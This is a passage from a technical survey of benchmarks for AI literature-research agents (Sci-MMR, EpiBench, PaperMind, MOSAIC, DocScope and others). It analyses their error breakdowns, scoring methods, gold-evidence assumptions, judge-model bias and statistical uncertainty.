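Sci-MMR, from September 2026, has 235 tasks in biology, chemistry, computer science and physics. Each task stays within one paper, and the model gets the figures at the start, so it has nothing to search for. The median task involves five figure panels, and a few very large tasks raise the average to nine.

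Li and colleagues represent each paper's argument as a graph. Figures support observations, observations support intermediate claims, and those support a final claim, which is the reference answer. For every observation, experts marked the region of the figure where it is visible. If a task has a set *V* of required observations, the evidence coverage of an answer *r* is

$$E=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{e\in V}m(e,r)$$

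where *m* is 1 if the answer states the observation and 0 if it doesn't. A typical task needs three observations. An answer that states two of them has a coverage of 0.67, but it does not count as having recovered the complete evidence.

The results below are averages over all 235 tasks.

| Model | Correct, figures only | Evidence coverage, figures only | Correct, with cropping tools | Correct, with evidence supplied as text |
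|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 58.5% | 69.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 43.8% | 52.3% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.5% | 61.5% | 50.6% | 75.3% |
| Average of eight models | 46.1% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 73.5% |

Li and colleagues report that the share of correct answers is more than 20 points higher than the share with complete evidence. Average coverage in the table (51.1%) is still higher than average accuracy (46.1%), because coverage includes answers that state only some of the evidence. A model that states each of three observations 51% of the time, independently, would state all three only 13% of the time. Only 554 of the 1,880 answers stated at least 80% of the required evidence.

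One reason an answer can be right without its evidence is that the question and captions can reveal it. With only the captions, the models got 38.7% right, not far below the 46.1% they got with the figures. Intern-S2, the weakest model, did better with the captions alone (36.6%) than with the figures (26.8%).

A model may also know or guess the answer. In another PaperScope trace, Grok 4 correctly named SAC and IQL as the two algorithms that a group of papers built on. The only search result the trace shows is a seemingly unrelated paper about training language models. The trace is abridged, so the search may also have returned the right papers. But both algorithms are standard choices in their areas, so a well-informed guess would have had a good chance of being right.

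Part of the evidence is sometimes enough to support the conclusion. The graph shows one way to support it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that others can be equally valid.

The model may also have used evidence that it didn't mention, since the measure counts only evidence that appears in the answer. When Intern-S2 got cropping tools, its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 34.0% while its evidence coverage fell from 41.8% to 32.6%. Coverage may have fallen because the model wrote shorter answers.

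Answers that stated more of the evidence were still right more often. Those that stated less than 20% of it were right 25% of the time, compared with 63% for those that stated at least 80%. About one in seven correct answers stated less than 20% of the evidence, which makes them hard for a reader to check.

### How much of the failure lies in acquiring evidence

Li and colleagues attribute 57.2% of wrong answers to failures in acquiring evidence and 31.8% to failures in reasoning. The rest fit neither group. They assigned causes by comparing each wrong answer with the answers the same model gave when it had cropping tools and when it had the evidence as text.

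| Cause | Share of 1,014 wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Did not find all the relevant regions | 40.1% |
| Got the evidence as text but did not fully use it | 14.0% |
| Found the regions but did not extract the evidence | 3.1% |
| Had the evidence but misinterpreted it | 27.5% |
| Had the evidence and intermediate claims but gave the wrong final answer | 4.2% |
| Other | 11.0% |

The 57.2% is the sum of the first three rows, and the second row arguably doesn't belong there. In the second row's cases, the model was still wrong when it had the evidence as text, so acquiring evidence can't have been its only problem. In one example, a model received several constraints as text but used only one. If we count these cases as failures to use evidence, acquisition accounts for 43% of wrong answers and use for 46%.

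Models usually found some of the evidence but rarely all of it. Of the runs that used the cropping tool, 62.1% included at least one of the regions experts had marked, and only 12.7% included all of them. These figures may be too low, because a crop had to overlap closely with the experts' box to count. In one run, no crop met that standard, but the crops still showed enough for the model to answer correctly.

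Models could still answer incorrectly after cropping the right regions. One model cropped all seven marked regions for a geophysics question, but its answer stated only 14% of the evidence and proposed the wrong mechanism. Overall, the cropping tools corrected 260 wrong answers but made 175 right answers wrong.

Supplying the evidence as text helped much more, particularly on the hardest tasks, where average accuracy rose from 10.6% to 54.8%. Even when given all the evidence, the models still got almost half of these tasks wrong, and more searching would not have helped with those. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out in spring 2026, and their successors would probably score higher.

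### Reusing evidence over several turns

Researchers often ask a series of questions in which later ones depend on earlier findings. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work with 102 research episodes, most of them four to six turns long. In the early turns, the agent finds papers from hints or citations and extracts facts from their figures and tables. In the last turn, it has to combine evidence from several papers.

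In that last turn, the agent has no tools and has to answer from its memory, a record of everything it retrieved earlier in the episode. If it needs a figure it didn't open, it can't open it now.

GPT-5.2 drafted the episodes from a pool of 485 papers on computer vision and machine learning. Five annotators with PhDs then made substantial changes to 86% of the episodes. Two computer scientists with PhDs also worked through the episodes with the same tools. An episode counts as a success only if every turn is right.

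| Who answered | Earlier turns right | Final turn right | Whole episode right | Required evidence opened, in correct turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.0% | 95.7% | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.6% | 59.4% | 39.6% | 86.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 81.9% | 57.6% | 35.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 52.9% | 14.7% | 69.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 31.6% | 38.2% | 2.9% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 succeeded on 29.2% of the harder episodes. The overall figures are safer for comparing models, because the published percentages are consistent with each other only if the split between easy and hard episodes differed from model to model.

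Much of the low success rate comes from errors accumulating across turns. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 87.6% of earlier turns and 59.4% of final turns. With four earlier turns per episode, it would complete about 35% of episodes if its errors were independent (0.876⁴ × 0.594). It completed 39.6%. Its success rate was lowest on the final turn, where the experts also had their largest lead.

When Dong and colleagues allowed tools in the final turn, success rose substantially. Either the agents hadn't collected everything they needed, or they couldn't find it again in a long history. An ordinary literature agent can reopen a paper, so this problem would probably spoil fewer answers in practice than EpiBench's main scores suggest. Success also rose when the step limit went from 5 to 10 per turn, but hardly changed from 10 to 15.

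The last column of the table covers only correct answers. GLM-4.5V had opened 29% of the evidence those answers required, which suggests that it often guessed or relied on what it already knew. It also got more of the final turns right than the earlier ones, although the final turns were supposed to be harder. Some questions are multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. Even the experts opened 87% of the required evidence, so answering without opening all of it doesn't necessarily mean guessing.

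The experts took about 23 minutes per episode and GPT-5.2 took about six, so an agent's draft could save time even at this success rate if checking it is faster than doing the work from scratch.

### Combining a paper with outside sources

*PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of synthesis. The model gets one paper and a question that also requires information from a second source, such as another part of the paper, a cited work or Wikipedia. Judging by the reported percentages, there are about 700 of these questions, in seven fields from physics to agriculture. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write them by picking out a statement with an unexplained concept and finding a second source that describes the concept. The researchers then checked and revised the questions by hand.

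GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or higher counted as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most right, 42.0%, but it may have benefited from helping to write the questions. Claude 3 Haiku came second with 23.9%. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, got 18.7%. All seven models tested were old by 2026, and several date from 2024.

When Zhao and colleagues told the models which outside sources to use, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average grade rose from 2.99 to 3.75, while Qwen3-VL-4B's rose only from 2.45 to 2.68. Finding the source was evidently a large part of Gemini's difficulty, but most of the smaller model's difficulty remained. On PaperScope, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only two more questions out of 100 correctly when it had the right papers. The gain was probably smaller there because PaperScope's questions depend on figures, while PaperMind's second sources are mostly text.

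Some models also stop gathering evidence too soon. PaperMind has a separate task in which models answer questions from peer reviewers. One reviewer asked how a method improved on an earlier system, DeepCoder, apart from its test results. Qwen3-VL-4B looked only at the paper itself, while Gemini 2.5 Pro also searched for DeepCoder on the web and on arXiv. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed 77% of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors on this task to stopping without enough evidence.

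A higher limit on tool calls does not fix this. On the evidence questions, Qwen3-VL-4B's average grade stayed between 2.37 and 2.50 as the limit rose from four calls to ten. The model made only about 2.4 calls per question, so it rarely reached even the lowest limit.

### A classification of shortfalls

These studies use different names for errors, but most of the errors fit five types. The table gives the shares from the two studies that published a full breakdown.

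| Shortfall | What goes wrong | Grok 4 on PaperScope (40 failures) | Eight models on Sci-MMR (1,014 wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing item | The agent never gets a paper, figure or panel it needs | 20% | 40% |
| Misread value | It has the right figure or table but takes the wrong value from it | 37.5% | 3% |
| Wrong alignment | It compares values with different definitions, units or conditions | No separate count | No separate count |
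| Broken inference | It has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion | 22.5% | 32%, or 46% including evidence supplied but not used |
| Unsupported claim | It states something that its sources do not support | 15% | No separate count |

The remaining 5% on PaperScope are the papers that were too long, and the remaining 11% on Sci-MMR are the "other" cases.

The two studies disagree most about misread values, mainly because they define them differently. Sci-MMR counts an answer as a failure to extract evidence only if the model had cropped every marked region. If the model misread one panel and never cropped another, Sci-MMR counts the error as a missing item. PaperScope has no such rule. Its sample is also small, and its 95% confidence interval for misread values runs from about 24% to 53%.

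Wrong alignment has no reported rate of its own, but it is probably more common than that suggests. PaperScope counts a value from the wrong table row as an extraction error, and would probably count a comparison between unlike quantities as a reasoning error. Neither study varied the experimental conditions between sources to see whether a model would notice. For a question like the one about the three sodium cells, wrong alignment is the error a reader is least likely to catch, because every number in the answer matches its source.

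Giving each failure a single cause also hides any later errors in the same run. If the 20% share of missing items held for all 64 reasoning questions Grok 4 got wrong, about 13 of them failed because of the search. Supplying the right papers raised its score by only nine, so the agent may have made a different mistake later on some of those 13.

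## How answers are scored and what the scores leave out

An agent's score depends on how the grader compares its answer with the reference answer. The common methods reward different things, and some can give a fairly high score to an answer with no correct facts.

### Four ways to compare answers

Exact match is the simplest scoring method. PaperScope uses it for its reasoning questions. One of its sample answers is "HalfCheetah, 1.8*1e5", which gives a simulated task and a number of training steps. A strict comparison would reject "HalfCheetah, 180,000 steps", although it means the same thing. Exact match works best for names, yes-or-no answers and numbers in a fixed format.

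Multiple choice, as in LitQA2, avoids this problem because the grader only has to identify the chosen option. But the options also give clues, and a system that guesses at random among four gets about 25% right.

A judging model can grade free text. For the single-paper questions in QASPER, Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro label each answer correct, partial or incorrect, and only "correct" earned credit. For longer answers, the judge usually gets a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. ScholarQA-CS2, the part of AstaBench that tests long answers about computer science, averages four scores:

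- the share of the rubric's points that the answer covers
- the share of its paragraphs that address the question
- the share of its claims that the citations fully support
- the share of its citations that support their claims

The most detailed method splits both answers into single facts. Suppose the reference answer about the three sodium cells contains five facts, and the agent's answer makes four statements, two of which match. Factual precision *P* is 2/4, or 0.5, and factual recall *R* is 2/5, or 0.4. F1 combines them:

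$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times0.5\times0.4}{0.5+0.4}\approx0.44$$

A true statement missing from the reference answer lowers precision just as a false one does, so adding useful detail can lower an agent's F1 score.

### MOSAIC's composite score

MOSAIC combines factual F1 with a measure of how similar the two answers are as a whole. It takes the cosine between the answers' SPECTER2 embeddings and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

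$$\text{Composite}=0.75\,F_1+0.25\,\frac{\cos+1}{2}$$

If the answer about the sodium cells has a cosine of 0.9, its composite score is 0.75 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.57. An answer with the same cosine but no correct facts still scores 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. Such an answer is quite possible because SPECTER2 mainly captures topic, and an answer that names the wrong cell and gives the wrong lifetimes is still about sodium cells.

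This floor makes weak systems look closer to strong ones than they are.

| System | Coverage | Composite | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VecTree-RAG | 0.532 | 0.547 | 0.170 |
| Static search, 232 passages | 0.294 | 0.503 | 0.033 |
| Search-o1 | 0.318 | 0.489 | 0.134 |
| Static search, reranked | 0.114 | 0.334 | 0.174 |
| RAPTOR | 0.073 | 0.329 | 0.097 |

VecTree-RAG covered seven times as many of the reference facts as RAPTOR, but its composite score was only 1.7 times as high. Zhong and colleagues don't report the cosine similarities. If they were all about 0.9, they would account for 72% of RAPTOR's score and 43% of VecTree-RAG's.

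A constant added to both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the floor doesn't explain why the 232-passage search came so close to VecTree-RAG. If the two systems' cosines are equal, the 0.044 gap in the composite corresponds to a gap of about 0.06 in F1, far less than the 0.24 gap in coverage. VecTree-RAG's answers therefore probably had lower factual precision, with more statements that had no match in the reference answer. Those statements lower the score whether they are errors or correct additions.

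### What gold evidence assumes

Evidence recall assumes that the annotators marked every page that supports the answer as gold, and that the agent used the pages it opened.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested the first assumption on two benchmarks of long documents. In one example, the gold evidence is a chart on page 7, but the text on that page gives the same number, and so do a chart and a sentence on page 34. In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the gold evidence. In MMDocRAG, 28% had a passage or image outside the gold evidence that sufficed to establish a required fact. A language model annotated the questions, and two people who rechecked 60 of them found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this raises both figures to about a third.

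A search that finds a copy gets no credit. The table shows recall@1 for 46 questions with a copy on another page.

| Search | Only gold pages count | Any page with the fact counts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (text) | 19.6% | 43.5% |
| E5-base (text) | 19.6% | 39.1% |
| ColPali (page images) | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| ColQwen2 (page images) | 43.5% | 56.5% |

Text search gains more from the correction, so ColQwen2's lead over BM25 falls from 24 points to 13. Comparisons of text and image search may therefore understate how well text search performs when the gold evidence is a chart whose values also appear in the prose. Over all 208 questions, the correction raised scores by only 3 to 5 points. Copies of the evidence were rare (4%) when it was a single figure, so questions that depend on a plot are less affected.

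The second assumption, that the labels mark every relevant document, fails to different degrees. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) had GPT-4o relabel the top 50 results for each query in a medical collection. The original labels marked an average of 0.81 relevant documents per query, and GPT-4o marked 9.11. GPT-4o may have marked too many, but the collection also contains many near-identical questions and answers, which could explain some of the increase. In *MRMR* (2025), people checked 120 top results for each of two kinds of task and found that the labels had missed only 2.5% to 3.3%.

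Some benchmarks are built without checking whether other sources could also support an answer. IRPAPERS assigns one gold page to each question, whereas Shorten and colleagues note that questions in ViDoRe V3 have an average of 5.1 relevant pages. *ADRA-Bank* (2025) treats a review article's whole bibliography as gold evidence, even though a different set of papers might support an equally good review.

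Gold pages can also be wrong, especially when a question draws on several documents. *VL-DocIR* (2026) reports a human audit of 800 questions that found the annotations fully correct for 93% of questions overall but 88.5% of cross-document ones. For cross-document questions on biomedical papers from PubMed, the figure was 80% (40 of 50). If the gold set includes an unnecessary page, an agent that found everything it needed still appears to have missed a page.

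VisDocAgentBench has one of the more careful checks for other pages that fit a query. Hu and colleagues compared each query with every page of the papers involved and with the ten closest pages in the whole collection, and reworded or replaced the query if another page also fitted. The check could still have missed a valid page in an unrelated paper if that page ranked below tenth.

The third assumption is hard to test. MOSAIC's evidence recall counts every gold page that the agent opens, even if the model ignores it. One test is to cover the gold evidence and see whether the answer changes. Yuan and colleagues tried this with four models, on questions where the input also contained a copy of that evidence. With only the gold evidence covered, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% with every copy covered. Covering only the gold evidence would therefore often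 suggest that an answer didn't depend on the document when it did. Covering every copy shows that the model needed the fact, but not which page it got the fact from.

### Why different measures rank systems differently

*Faithfulness* is the share of an answer's statements that follow from the text the system retrieved. It differs from accuracy because a faithful answer can repeat an error in a source, and a correct answer can come from the model's memory.

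A system that retrieves little and stays close to it can be faithful and still leave out most of the answer. On MOSAIC, the reranked static search had the highest faithfulness and the lowest evidence recall, while the 232-passage search had the reverse. VecTree-RAG had the highest coverage and ranked second on faithfulness and evidence recall.

All the faithfulness scores were low, with the best at 17%. One likely reason is that the judge accepted only statements that followed directly from the text, while about half the questions require a conclusion that no single paper states. The judge may also have been unreliable at checking answers against 232 passages.

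*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each stage of answering separately. Each of its 1,124 questions is about one long PDF, which the model gets in full. The model has to name the pages that contain evidence, mark the relevant regions on them, state the facts it found there and then answer the question.

| Model | Correct answers | Pages (F1) | Regions (F1) | Facts that match the evidence |
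|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 87.6% | 39.7% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 86.0% | 42.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7% | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.4% |

Gemini gave the most correct answers, Claude stated the most accurate facts, and GPT-5.4 was best at marking where the evidence was. Even the best model had a complete chain of evidence for only 29% of its correct answers. Sci-MMR found a similar gap on scientific figures.

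### When the same model writes and grades the questions

DeepSeek models wrote the questions for MOSAIC and graded the answers. On two other benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues compared the judge's grades with simple mechanical checks. The grades matched the checks on 99.0% of 387 yes-or-no answers and 99.8% of 470 multiple-choice answers. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't measure how well the judge grades long answers.

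Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured how much models favor themselves when they write and grade the tests they take. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a translation test, took all three tests and graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average. When a model only wrote the test, it ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher than it did on the other models' tests. When it also graded the translations, the advantage was 0.26 to 0.55 places. The tests used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and the bias is probably smaller for papers in English.

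How much language-model judges favor their own answers, or those from their own model family, varies widely between studies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested judges that graded the accuracy of retrieval-based answers. Two of them favored their own family by only 1.0 and 1.8 points, less than the judges differed in strictness. Style probably matters more when a judge ranks whole answers than when it checks whether an answer is correct.

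On MOSAIC, all five systems used the same DeepSeek model to write their answers, so a scoring preference for that model's style should affect them about equally. Such a preference could still raise all the scores, or help whichever system writes most like the reference answers.

### Filtered and leaked questions

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why a filter like PaperScope's, which drops questions that particular models can answer, can put those models at a disadvantage. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question only if fewer than two of four models answer it correctly. When exactly one of the other three models gets a question right, the benchmark drops it if model A also gets it right and keeps it if A gets it wrong. Taking part in the filtering can therefore lower A's score on the final benchmark but never raise it.

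Strictly, this holds only if the same answers are used for filtering and for the final score. However, Li found that on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty carried over to answers given in a different prompt format. When half the filtering models came from one family, other models in that family were also at a small disadvantage. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoided the direct effect by filtering with open-weight models and testing proprietary ones.

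Conversely, a model may answer correctly without finding the evidence, either from its training or by guessing, as happened with some IRPAPERS questions. Feng and colleagues tested their questions on six models without the documents and discarded the ones the models could answer.

An agent with web access may also find the benchmark itself. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers blocked datasets, papers, blogs and any other pages that contained both the questions and their answers. AstaBench limits searches to papers from before a cut-off date, such as June 2025 for PaperFindingBench. This prevents newer papers from affecting the results, as Bragg and colleagues explain, but it can't remove anything from a model's training data.

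### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its authors could have asked. For a share *p* of *n* questions answered correctly, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

| Score | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 49 questions | 53% | 39% to 66% |
| 74 of 120 questions | 62% | 53% to 70% |
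| 81 of 120 questions | 68% | 59% to 75% |

The last two rows are the recall@1 results of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on VisDocAgentBench. The overlap between their intervals isn't enough to tell which model is better, because both answered the same questions. The comparison depends on how often only one of them was right. The same difference of seven questions could arise if Opus alone found 17 targets and GPT alone found 10, or if Opus alone found 7 and GPT alone found none. A split at least as uneven as the first would occur by chance about 25% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second less than 2% of the time.

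MOSAIC's scores are averages of partial credit, so the Wilson formula gives only a rough upper limit on their uncertainty. For a difference between two systems on the same 49 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96*s*/7, where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. VecTree-RAG's composite score is 0.044 higher than that of the 232-passage search, but this lead is statistically significant only if *s* is below about 0.16, and Zhong and colleagues don't report *s*. The lead of 0.24 in coverage would be significant for any *s* up to 0.85, which is close to the largest value possible. Running each system three times reduces the effect of randomness in its answers, but not the uncertainty from using only 49 questions.

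### How well judges agree with experts

Judges do well when an answer is short and clearly right or wrong. In *QuArch* (2025), which covers computer architecture, a judge matched the experts' consensus on 89.4% of 925 answers. The experts agreed with each other about 91% of the time.

Long answers are much harder to score. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts compare reports from six research systems on ScholarQA-CS2 questions. The judge's overall scores matched an expert's preference in 51.6% of 600 comparisons, and two experts agreed in 55.0%. These figures understate agreement because they count it as a disagreement when only one side chose a tie. With half credit for those cases, agreement between experts rises to 82.9%.

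The judge ranked systems better than it ranked single answers. Its Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single answers. It also agreed less with experts who had written the questions about their own research (57.3% of 75 comparisons) than with experts working near their field (65.0% of 60 comparisons). With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

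Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, found a larger gap. They collected about 3,000 judgments from 105 researchers, who compared literature reviews on topics they knew. On overall usefulness, experts agreed with each other 86% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 61% of the time. The judge ranked the human drafts eighth of ten, although the experts ranked them first. The experts probably agreed with each other more than those in the ScholarQA-CS2 study did because the reviews differed more in quality. Hwang and colleagues also saw agreement rise when they compared only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

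Two smaller studies are more favorable to judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with individual experts on research reports 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The study had only ten pairs of reports, and the interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%. In *InsightPro* (2026), which covers research ideas, GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts and 0.43 for a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B. Newer judges may also do better on literature answers, but neither study tested that.

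The way researchers ask for human opinions can also inflate agreement with the judge. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), people saw the judge's scores and reasons and called 97.5% of them reasonable, but accepting a grade that seems defensible is easier than arriving at the same grade independently.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to use judges from other model families. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a system for a scientific facility. GPT writes the answers, Claude grades them, and Gemini grades them again. The two judges agreed well on individual facts (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). *SciEGQA* (2025) takes a majority vote of five judges from different families.

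Having several models vote on a score reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but not of preferences that the models share. In LitReview Arena, two judge models from different companies agreed with each other on overall usefulness 75% of the time. One of them was also compared with experts, and it agreed with them less often than it agreed with the other model. Such judges could make the same mistake, and their agreement could make the wrong score look reliable.

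Zhao and colleagues instead showed the judge examples of expert decisions on similar reviews, together with research gaps that human authors had identified. The correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings of systems rose from 0.47 to 0.79. However, a judge trained on experts' preferences may also learn to favor fashionable topics and familiar styles.

Hwang and colleagues recommend comparing each part of a score with human grades for that part. When experts and the judge assessed the same claims, they agreed on 69% to 75% of citation judgments. The citation scores agreed far less with the experts' overall preferences. To score evidence, Yuan and colleagues recommend listing every page that establishes each fact and giving credit for any of them.

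A reference answer can also combine several experts' answers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered questions about cancer research papers. For 17% of the 488 questions in the agreement analysis, no two experts gave the same answer. For the long-answer questions, the researchers merged the three experts' answers into one reference, so a system could get credit for a point that only one expert had made.
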